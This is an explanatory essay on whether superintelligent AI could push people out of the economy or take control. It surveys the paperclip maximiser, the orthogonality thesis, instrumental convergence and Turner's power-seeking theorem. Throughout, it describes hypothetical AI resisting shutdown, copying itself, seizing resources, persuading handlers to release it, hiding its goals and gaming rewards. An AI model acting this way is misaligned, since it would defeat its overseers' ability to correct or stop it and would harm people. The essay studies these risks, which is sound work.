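# Would superintelligent AI push humanity out of the economy or off the planet?

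## What is the worry, and what does each side assume?

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one yet, and philosophers, computer scientists and economists disagree about what would happen to people if someone did. One fear is that such a system would pursue a goal that takes no account of people, and would take over their work, their resources or the planet in the process. The best-known reply is that a machine capable of this would understand the world and its makers' wishes too well to do it by mistake. A separate argument, from economics, is that if AI systems do nearly everything more cheaply than people can, ordinary buying and selling might push most people out of the economy even if no AI misbehaves.

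### Where the worry comes from

The idea that machines might take control is about as old as the computer. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) traces it back at least to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that people should expect this to happen at some stage.

Another British mathematician, I. J. Good, gave it the form that people still quote. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make,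 provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. An article in Gizmodo quotes the passage without that condition, stopping at "the last invention that man need ever make". Good was in favor of building the machine, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

The paperclip example comes from Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he wrote that superintelligence would differ from other inventions in several ways, including that its motives need not resemble human motives. It might wish only to serve humanity, or it might equally have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. In his account of how this could happen, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake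 in designing the system's goals, and the resulting machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom's whole paperclip story is two passing remarks in a short paper, and later writers added details. In Häggström's retelling, the machine also turns every human into paperclips, which Bostrom left readers to infer.

Bostrom used the paperclip story to warn against anthropomorphism, or picturing a machine's mind as a human one, and to show how much would depend on the goal its designers first gave it. The machine does not malfunction in the usual sense, since it does what its goal requires with enormous skill. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) draws the same lesson, that the machine causes the catastrophe as a step towards its goal, without malice. The journalist Singal notes in *Will AI Kill You?* that people who fear AI have long used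 the example to make this point.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom advised building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care. He thought it would probably arrive sooner or later and could help with other dangers, above all weapons built with advanced nanotechnology.

The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and his former employer OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders promised in response a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The claims were not new, according to a sceptical essay in Prospect, since Bostrom had set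 them out in a 2014 book.

### Terms, and three different outcomes

Bostrom defines superintelligence as a mind far ahead of the ablest people in almost every area, including scientific inventiveness, wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Corporations can do things that no individual can, but they do not qualify either, because they are too loosely knit to count as one intellect and do worse than a single person in many fields.

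The worry does not require this much. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a careful statement of the worry, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) assumes only that a system beats the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, engineering and persuasion.

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else. In the story, paperclips are the final goal, while steel, electricity and factory sites are instrumental ones. Misalignment means that a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend. The term covers everything from a chatbot that flatters when its developers wanted candour to the paperclip machine. Carlsmith uses it more narrowly, for systems that seek power in unintended ways because something is wrong with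 their objectives.

People who discuss the danger often treat three different outcomes as one. Displacement means people lose their role in production and the income that comes with it. Disempowerment means they lose the ability to steer their own future, whether or not they survive. Extinction means no people are left.

These outcomes can occur separately. A displaced population might still vote, own the machines and live well on the proceeds, while a disempowered one might live in comfort without controlling its own fate, like chimpanzees in a well-run reserve. A takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain control against human wishes, would bring disempowerment, but people could also hand over control gradually. The phrase "existential catastrophe", common in this literature, covers more than one of these outcomes. Carlsmith uses it for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential,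 and he includes permanent disempowerment by runaway systems even if nobody dies.

### The worry, step by step

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whose version Häggström examines, compress the worry into two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. From these it follows that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Carlsmith uses six premises, two of them about whether people will be able to build such systems and will have reason to. Five steps are enough to keep the main points of dispute apart:

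1. People build superintelligent systems, and these systems act as agents: they make plans and carry them out in pursuit of goals.
2. The goals of such a system may leave people out.
3. For most goals, control of resources is useful.
4. The system could prevail over people who tried to stop it.
5. Once in control, it would have no sufficient reason to leave room for people.

The worry first assumes that the AI is an agent, because a machine that only answers questions has no projects for people to get in the way of. Carlsmith's everyday example of an agent is a traveller who wants to go to New York, buys a ticket, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. He adds a condition he calls strategic awareness, which requires the system to model the world well enough to represent what would follow from gaining power over people. Bostrom expected a general superintelligence to meet such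 conditions, since it could take the initiative and make its own plans, and he thought "autonomous agent" described it better than "tool".

Two claims support the premise about goals. The philosophical claim, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The practical claim is that designers find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI to do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists this difficulty first among the reasons for concern. Carlsmith's premise also explains why someone might deploy an AI with the wrong goals. He supposes that it will be much harder to build a system that never seeks power in unintended ways than to build one that would do so in some situations but still looks attractive to deploy. Developers might then deploy a useful system with a flaw they have not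 found or have decided to accept.

That premise uses the word "may," so it supports only the conclusion that there is a risk of unknown size. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely must also think that the way developers actually build these systems is likely to produce goals that leave people out.

The argument that an indifferent machine would be dangerous depends on resources being useful to it. The general claim, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including resources and staying in operation. If this claim is false, a machine with an odd goal might be only a nuisance.

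Bostrom and Carlsmith picture different ways AI could prevail. Bostrom imagined that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival and could bring about almost any outcome it aimed at. He thought that even on an isolated computer with only a text connection to the outside, it might persuade its handlers to release it. Carlsmith's scenario does not require a single all-powerful machine. Many systems seek power in many places, and the failures add up until practically all of humanity has permanently lost control. He compares this with a nuclear accident, where contamination spreads and is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the cleanup.

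Only the last premise takes the argument as far as extinction. If it fails while the other four hold, people survive under a system they cannot control. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) supports this premise with what it calls the Human Fragility Argument: people could not survive in most of the states that the earth might be in, so a system powerful enough to remake the planet, and released without any effort to make it safe for humans, would probably bring about one of those states. On this view, the system could cause extinction without having any reason to kill people, because it had no reason to keep the air, the temperature and the farmland as people require them.

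All five steps concern future systems. Coxon told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction, as the International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, which is the intelligence explosion Good described.

### The understanding objection

Many people who hear the paperclip story have the same reaction: how can a machine be clever enough to conquer the world and too dim to see that nobody wanted this? Set out as an argument, the reaction has three premises:

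1. Displacing humanity would take broad understanding of the world, people included.
2. Broad understanding includes knowing what the makers meant by the goal they gave.
3. A system that knows what its makers meant acts on it.

If all three hold, a system able to displace humanity would not do so by mistake.

Suppose the owner of a stationery firm tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as it can, meaning as many as she can sell. To turn the earth into factories, the machine would have to outwit governments, buy or seize steel, and persuade many people to do things they would rather not do. Each of these takes a detailed understanding of what people want and how they use words. A machine with that understanding would almost certainly realize that the owner did not want the earth turned into factories.

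Bostrom anticipated the objection. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on part of his 2014 book, phrases it as "if it's so smart, won't it know what we meant?" In his 2003 paper, he drew on the same idea to suggest that designers need not specify a goal in full detail. They could ask the superintelligence to help work out what they really meant, which would lower the danger from clumsy wording.

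The objection's defenders most need to justify the step from knowing to acting, and they have offered different grounds for it. According to Häggström, Müller and Cannon appeal to ethics. They argue that a superintelligence by definition far exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest, including ethical reasoning, so it would work out that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong and would change its goal. This version relies on the AI's moral insight instead of its makers' wishes. The two could lead to the same behavior, or to rather different behavior if the makers' wishes were bad.

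*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from biology that intelligence always comes with values, so it is unrealistic to imagine a brilliant mind with an arbitrary goal added separately. In living organisms, knowledge and values evolved together because both serve survival and growth, and what an animal learns depends on what it needs.

People who hold the worry can accept that a superintelligence would know what its makers intended. The two sides disagree about whether that knowledge would determine what it does. The objection also addresses only mistakes by the programmers. Bostrom named another danger, that the creators might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves. Such a machine could understand its makers completely and do everything they wanted, and everyone else could still lose.

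### The economic route

People could also lose their place with every machine doing exactly what its owner asks. This argument again has three premises:

1. Machines come to do nearly all work more cheaply than people.
2. Scarce resources, such as land and energy, go to the highest bidder.
3. Most people own too little, apart from their ability to work, to bid against the owners of machines.

The first of these rests partly on a point Bostrom made in 2003, that once somebody has built an artificial mind, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it. A human bookkeeper takes some twenty years to raise and train, but a company with one AI system that can keep books can have ten thousand as soon as it has the computers. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that Coxon told the news agency AFP in November 2026 that AI was heading towards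 systems that "will do all aspects of human labor".

If a machine could do a bookkeeper's daily work for, say, five dollars, no employer would have a commercial reason to pay a person more than that. If people then crowded into the remaining jobs, pay would fall there too. If the market wage fell below the minimum a person needs to stay alive, which economists call the subsistence wage, people could no longer survive on their pay.

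Meanwhile, the things people need have other uses. If a hectare earns more under solar panels that feed a data centre than under wheat, the data centre's owner can outbid the farmer, and bread becomes more expensive. Wages fall while prices rise, even though nobody has broken a law or wished anyone harm. The understanding objection does not apply to this argument, which does not depend on a machine misunderstanding anything.

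The premise about bidding assumes that prices alone decide who gets what. Taxes, public pensions, rationing or a law that reserves farmland for food would each change the result. The premise about ownership is necessary because a person with enough land or shares in the machine companies could lose every job and still grow richer. By itself, the economic route ends in displacement, and in destitution for those who own nothing and receive no support. The owners are people too, so it leads to extinction only if property, or control over it, eventually passes from them to the machines.

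## Could a highly intelligent system pursue a narrow goal?

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. If the thesis is right, a highly intelligent system could have the goal in the paperclip story, though many people doubt that such a system could have a goal that no sensible person would.

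The orthogonality thesis takes its name from geometry, where "orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, each point stands for a possible agent. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The thesis allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

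Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which leaves out good judgement about which ends are worth having. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner, and so highly intelligent in the sense that matters for predicting what he will do.

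The thesis fits the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire. A walker who believes a bridge is rotten will stay off it only if she wants to avoid falling. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could have far more accurate beliefs than any person, including beliefs about what is good, and still pursue its original goal.

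Bostrom does not rely on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, a strong enough desire could outweigh them, or a very intelligent system might never acquire them. An AI might also be so unlike a person that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

### Possible, buildable or likely

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. It leaves open whether engineers could build a superintelligence with a narrow goal, and whether the usual training methods would tend to produce one. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of people.

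In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis but takes it closer to systems that could be built. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist both in theory and as physical systems. His theoretical example is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns about its surroundings and maximises whatever reward its designer defines. No real computer could run AIXI, so he needs a separate argument for physical agents.

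A highly intelligent system with a narrow goal may be possible to build but unlikely to arise. Shuffling a deck of cards into perfect order is also possible, but very unlikely. So the thesis that such a system is possible doesn't by itself show that the danger is large.

Whether a highly intelligent system could pursue a narrow goal also depends on its environment. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version is that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, and the weak version is that each such combination can exist in at least some environment.

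Häggström illustrates the difference with an imagined kidnapping. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and reads its code. It threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the ecosystem goal. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximiser agrees because that leads to more paperclips. Its old goal could not survive in that environment, but it gave up the goal under threat and learned nothing about right and wrong.

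### Would it see that its goal was wrong?

Without such a threat, a paperclip maximiser would have a reason to keep its goal. If it considered whether preserving ecosystems would be a better aim, it would compare the two by the number of paperclips, the only standard it has. Switching would lead to fewer paperclips, so it would not switch. Keeping a final goal is usually a good way to achieve it, an idea that writers on AI call goal integrity.

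The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above this narrow standard. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had always been to make paperclips only until something worthier came along. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal, which is the point in dispute.

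The objection is strongest if three philosophical claims are all true:

- Some moral truths are objective, a view called moral realism.
- A sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Knowing them moves an agent to act on them, a view called moral internalism.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it, but accepts that, if true, it would defeat most of his reasoning. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which 65.35% of metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

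He then argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence behave well. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent advice about right and wrong but feel no motivation to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but say she is not making genuine moral judgements, because a genuine judgement would motivate her. In the same way, an AI might say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. Internalism would imply that the AI did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but it would not prevent the killing.

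Even a superintelligence that acted on moral truth might not protect people. Häggström recalls a possibility Bostrom raised in his 2014 book, that the true morality requires agents to create as much pleasure as they can. A superintelligence following that morality might convert all available matter into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains.

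A more modest version of the objection holds that high intelligence and moral sensitivity usually go together. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Dung cites, observed that very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. The philosopher Peter Railton, pointing to cognitive deficits in psychopaths, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If he is right, most superintelligent systems might also become morally sensitive, though exceptions would be possible.

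Dung replies that skill in moral reasoning is different from wanting to act on its conclusions. This answers the idea that skill guarantees good behaviour, but it is a weaker objection to Railton, who makes a claim about which systems are likely to develop. Railton's evidence comes from humans, who share an evolutionary history and mostly grow up among other people, so it may not apply to machines.

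### Can a system learn its own final goal?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, raises another objection to the paperclip story, pointing out that "maximise paperclips" is a very incomplete instruction. It does not specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that snap at the first touch. Nor does it specify whether a clip still counts if there is no paper left for it to hold and nobody to use it. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn part of its goal.

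Petersen thinks a machine could learn its final goal through coherence, which means adjusting beliefs, plans and aims until they fit together. This is his answer to a problem he calls Hume's dilemma. To learn a goal, the machine seems to need a standard that tells it when it has got the goal right, and meeting that standard then looks like its real goal. Coherence avoids this, in his view, because it guides the reasoning without being a goal itself. He thinks people reason this way when they work out what they really want, as Scrooge does when he comes to value company over money.

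Petersen also uses coherence against Bostrom's treatment of the man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He borrows a character from the philosopher Sharon Street, Hortense, who has the same indifference and so books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so to carry out her plan she would have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that she changes her final goals twice a week, which by Bostrom's own account is bad planning.

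A coherent agent is not necessarily ethical. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. But Petersen believes any superintelligence would also hold certain other beliefs that, together with coherence, would make it behave ethically.

Petersen is right that the paperclip goal is less clear than it sounds, and that a machine filling in the details would have to reason about its aims. But it could do so without coming to care about people. It might decide that a paperclip must be made of steel, two centimetres long and strong enough to hold ten sheets, and still want as many as possible. His argument also doesn't cover simple goals that a machine does not have to learn. A system that could rewrite itself might trigger its own reward signal directly, which Petersen treats as a separate problem.

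### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis and the claim that a superintelligence could escape human control. They argue that the two cannot be validly combined in one argument, because each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. The claim about losing control concerns general intelligence, the kind people have but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal.

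Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, and they are harmless because they only deal with the board. Müller and Cannon argue that a Go program would have to consider things outside the game to become dangerous, for instance that it could not win if somebody switched it off. They see this ability to step back from a task as a mark of general intelligence. They ask why a program that could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go, and they call a line between such thoughts arbitrary.

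Häggström replies that being able to consider a statement is different from accepting it. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. By the program's own standard, nothing matters more than winning at Go, so it can consider the idea that something else matters more and reject it as false. A moral realist would answer that the program's standard is not the only one, which leads back to the three claims about moral truth.

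The line between means and ends is less arbitrary than Müller and Cannon suggest. The program can test a new means by checking whether it would help it win, but it has no similar test for a new end. Müller and Cannon's objection also depends on defining superintelligence as better than humans at almost everything, including ethics, while Carlsmith's version of the worry requires only an advantage in tasks that bring power. They themselves conclude that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage.

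Critics' strongest point is that people, the only general intelligences anyone has observed, revise their goals. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, lists messy human motives among four possible weaknesses in the theory of fixed final goals. The others are moral realism, goals that refer to themselves, and physicist Max Tegmark's concern that it may be hard to define everyday goals exactly in terms of arrangements of particles. Häggström calls the theory tentative, but he knows of no other framework for predicting what highly intelligent systems would want. He also discusses problems with the distinction between instrumental and final goals in an interview about the paper, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Haggstrom on AI motivations and risk* (2019).

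### Do knowledge and values develop together?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues that a mind with one fixed goal would not be very intelligent. His argument starts from the frame problem, which is that an agent must find what is relevant without examining everything. A chess player who chooses among roughly 30 moves at each of about 60 turns faces some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. No computer could check them all, and the real world offers far more options than chess.

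Animals manage this through values such as pain, hunger and fear, which direct their attention to what matters for survival. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead learn from huge quantities of human writing which words are likely to come next, and Heylighen argues that they absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge. If a user asked a very capable model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it would draw on what people have written about wire and machinery. It would not suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step. Heylighen accepts that a company could force a model to maximise one quantity, but he thinks this would bring back the frame problem and make the model less intelligent.

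This is a good reason to expect models trained on human writing to start with many human values, but a weaker argument that intelligence and narrow goals cannot go together. Chess programs cannot check 10⁸⁸ sequences either, but they beat every human player with a single goal. They can learn what is relevant by learning which positions tend to lead to a win. Heylighen could fairly answer that chess, unlike the world, has fixed rules, and nobody has shown that a system could learn what is relevant everywhere from a single narrow goal.

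### How training could produce the wrong goal

Developers train models to predict text and also use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. Dung argues that this method already separates goals from ability. Designers can train a system to excel under almost any reward rule, however silly, as long as rewards are not too rare.

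An AI can end up with a wrong goal because its designers write the wrong rule, which researchers call misspecification. In Dung's example, designers want a program to play a video game well, so they reward it for points. The program becomes very good at earning points, but it does this by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as they intended. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a designer can misspecify goals before training, during the further training that follows it, or after deployment.

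Even when designers write the right rule, a system can learn the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that earns the same reward as the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests in a maze, and each chest needed a key. The training mazes had many chests and few keys, so collecting every key worked well. When the researchers moved the agent to mazes with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. The agent had learned to value keys, and its training had not shown it the difference between collecting keys and opening chests.

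The key-collecting agent is a problem for part of Dung's argument, because he treats the reward rule as determining a system's goal. But the example is still worrying for designers, since it means that even a perfect reward rule may not give a system the goal they want.

Both examples are harmless, and it is unclear how far they scale up. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that no known case of misgeneralisation comes close to what a catastrophe would require, and that many involve very simple systems. Any current language model could explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests, but it might still make that kind of mistake, and only tests on trained models can show how often this happens. The paper also says that wrong goals may be difficult to detect, because advanced systems are hard to interpret and a system with such a goal might have a reason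 to hide it. The lack of serious known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if developers could read a system's goals directly.

Dung leaves open whether great ability would limit which goals a system could have. Designers can train a game-playing program on almost any reward, but a superintelligence would have to handle a huge range of complicated tasks in the real world, and perhaps only some rewards could teach all of that. Developers currently train general-purpose models on enormous amounts of human writing and on people's ratings of the answers. They aren't trying to make these models care only about paperclips, so a goal that narrow would have to emerge from this training by accident.

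## Why would a harmless goal lead an AI to take resources from people?

Even if developers are unlikely to end up with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, some people worry that an AI with a more ordinary goal would also seek resources. They base this on instrumental convergence, the idea that resources are useful for achieving most goals.

Critics often reply that this attributes human ambition to machines. People compete for rank and territory partly because winning helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and a computer has no such ancestors. The psychologist Steven Pinker has raised this objection, as have the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in their 2019 article "Don't Fear the Terminator". *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites these critics for the possibility that fears of power-seeking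 AI come from anthropomorphism.

The usual answer is that resources would help the AI reach its goal, so it could take them without any urge to dominate anyone. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, illustrates this reasoning with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A coffee-fetching robot could try to stay on without fearing death, because it had worked out that it can't bring coffee without power. Money and electricity are useful in the same way, whether the goal is fetching coffee, curing diseases or making paperclips.

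This argument answers the objection about dominance because it predicts the machine's behaviour from what is useful to it, without assuming human emotions. But many useful things aren't worth fighting over, so the argument doesn't show how far a machine would go to get them.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes its opening example, a robot built to play chess. Omohundro wrote that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot can't win games while it is off, a copy could keep playing if the original were lost, and more computing power lets it look further ahead.

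Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls these tendencies drives and expects them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". That condition means careful designers might remove the drives. He also expects such systems to improve themselves and to express their goals as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is.

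In his 2012 paper, Bostrom listed five things that would help with a wide range of goals: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Suppose an AI's only goal is to cure malaria. It cannot finish the job if somebody switches it off, or if its owners retrain it to write advertisements. Better reasoning would help it find promising drugs, better technology would help it test them, and more money and laboratories would let it run more trials at once.

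Philosophers dispute parts of the list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that a rational agent has no obligation to preserve its goals. The claim about resources matters most here, because people need resources too. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The machine might turn the whole planet, including people, into computers to help with the proof.

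An AI would take resources from people only if taking them seemed to serve its goal better than buying them or doing without. Needing resources is not enough to lead to taking them. A bakery, for example, needs flour and buys it.

### When is a takeover worth the risk?

Suppose a paperclip-making AI can stay in its factory and make one million paperclips for certain. Or it can try to seize the world's steel and power stations. With probability p this succeeds and yields one trillion paperclips, and otherwise it yields none. If every paperclip counts as much as the last, the AI compares the average results:

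- Staying: 1,000,000
- Seizing: p × 1,000,000,000,000

Seizing resources produces more paperclips on average whenever p, the chance of success, is greater than one in a million. An attempt with a 1 in 500,000 chance would fail almost every time, but it would still produce an average of two million paperclips, twice what the factory makes.

This threshold depends on how the AI values extra paperclips and how many it could gain. If extra paperclips matter less the more there are, the AI will take fewer risks. Suppose it values a heap at the square root of its size. Then staying is worth 1,000, success is worth 1,000,000, and the AI tries to seize resources only if p is above one in a thousand. The number of paperclips it could gain matters even more. If the whole world could supply only two million, and the AI valued every paperclip equally, it would need better than even odds.

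An AI that wants one million paperclips and has no use for more would never gamble on seizing people's resources if its factory were certain to make them. If a flood or a power cut gave the factory a 1% chance of falling short, the AI would have a reason to buy a generator and store some steel, but it would prefer seizing resources only if that had more than a 99% chance of success. A limited goal is therefore much safer for people than an unlimited one, but it stops protecting them if a takeover becomes safer for the AI than its ordinary work. Whether any AI could be that sure of winning depends on how well people could resist.

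### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner and his colleagues tried to replace such examples with a proof. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states, such as positions in a game. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible discounted total.

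They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it like this:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state the agent is in, R(s) is the reward for being there, and V* is the highest total reward it can earn from that point on. E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control where it is now, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

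For example, if each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state can pick the better of the two, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With ten such states to choose from, its power is 10/11.

The main results compare two actions, a and b. Suppose that the futures open to the agent after a include a copy of the futures open after b, with the states relabelled, and that the agent can reach those futures only through a or b. Take any reward function and shuffle it, so that the same rewards land on different states. Then, for every reward function and every discount rate:

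(number of shuffles in which a is optimal) ≥ (number of shuffles in which b is optimal)

The action that keeps more options open never loses this count. Under similar conditions it also leads to more power for most shuffles.

Suppose an agent can shut down for good or move permanently to one of two other states, and the three states carry rewards of 5, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so an agent that cares equally about all future times would avoid shutdown in the other four. If there were 999 other states, all with different rewards, shutdown would be best in one case out of a thousand.

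Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player around a maze. Being caught leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. So for most reward functions it is best not to walk straight into a ghost, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

The proof counts shuffles of an AI's rewards without assuming that anyone picks one at random. The count can be used as a forecast only if every shuffle is about equally likely, which Turner and colleagues doubt because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their results cover only optimal behaviour in finite settings where the agent can see its exact state. Trained systems rarely behave optimally, though the researchers expect the main conclusions to carry over.

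"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proved that, under certain assumptions, optimal agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown, but it only conjectured that they would gather resources at others' expense. Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Clark reports that Turner and Tadepalli extended the results to a wider class of decision rules in 2022. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent which has learned some goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

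The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can then make an agent harmless by offering it Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as one because they are so alike. But if the agent would treat them as one, the number of states matters little, and so does the fact that shutdown is only one state.

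This is a serious problem for the theorem as a forecast but less of one for the paperclip argument. A machine that wants paperclips would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown because neither contains any paperclips. Its reason for staying on depends on its goal, not on the number of states.

Thorstad also objects that we can learn little from the shuffles about how a particular agent came to have its values. He would help an old lady across the street and would never rob her. His values could be shuffled so that robbery comes out best, and since there are many other crimes he could commit against her, most shuffles would favour some crime. But that doesn't mean he is honest by luck. The comparison with AI works only if training shapes an AI's values as reliably as upbringing shaped his, and the key-collecting agent shows that training can go wrong.

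### What if nobody knows the AI's goals?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis by assuming we know almost nothing about what a superintelligence wants. He thinks it may be fairer to expect a system trained for a task to want to do that task, but he sets this aside for the sake of argument. He assumes that we have no reason to expect the AI to like one possible world more than another, that it is as likely to like a world more than average as less, and that knowing how much it likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others.

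For a single decision between two acts, the AI is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is to gather resources and the other is to sit still. With three or more acts to choose from, it is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance.

The reason is that an act with one certain result is as good or as bad as that result, while the value of an act with many possible results is an average, which usually falls near the middle. If how much the AI likes each result follows a bell curve, the spread of an act's possible values is proportional to √(P₁² + P₂² + …), where the Ps are the probabilities of its results. This is 1 for an act with one certain result and 1/2 for an act with four equally likely results. Acts with a wider spread come out best more often, and also worst more often. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the three acts' chances of being best are 38%,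 33% and 29%.

When the AI makes a series of decisions, he also finds a bias towards preserving its current desires and a bias towards acts that leave it more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, better reasoning, new technology or resources as such. A new and disruptive AI that keeps itself running may leave more to chance than one that shuts itself down. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

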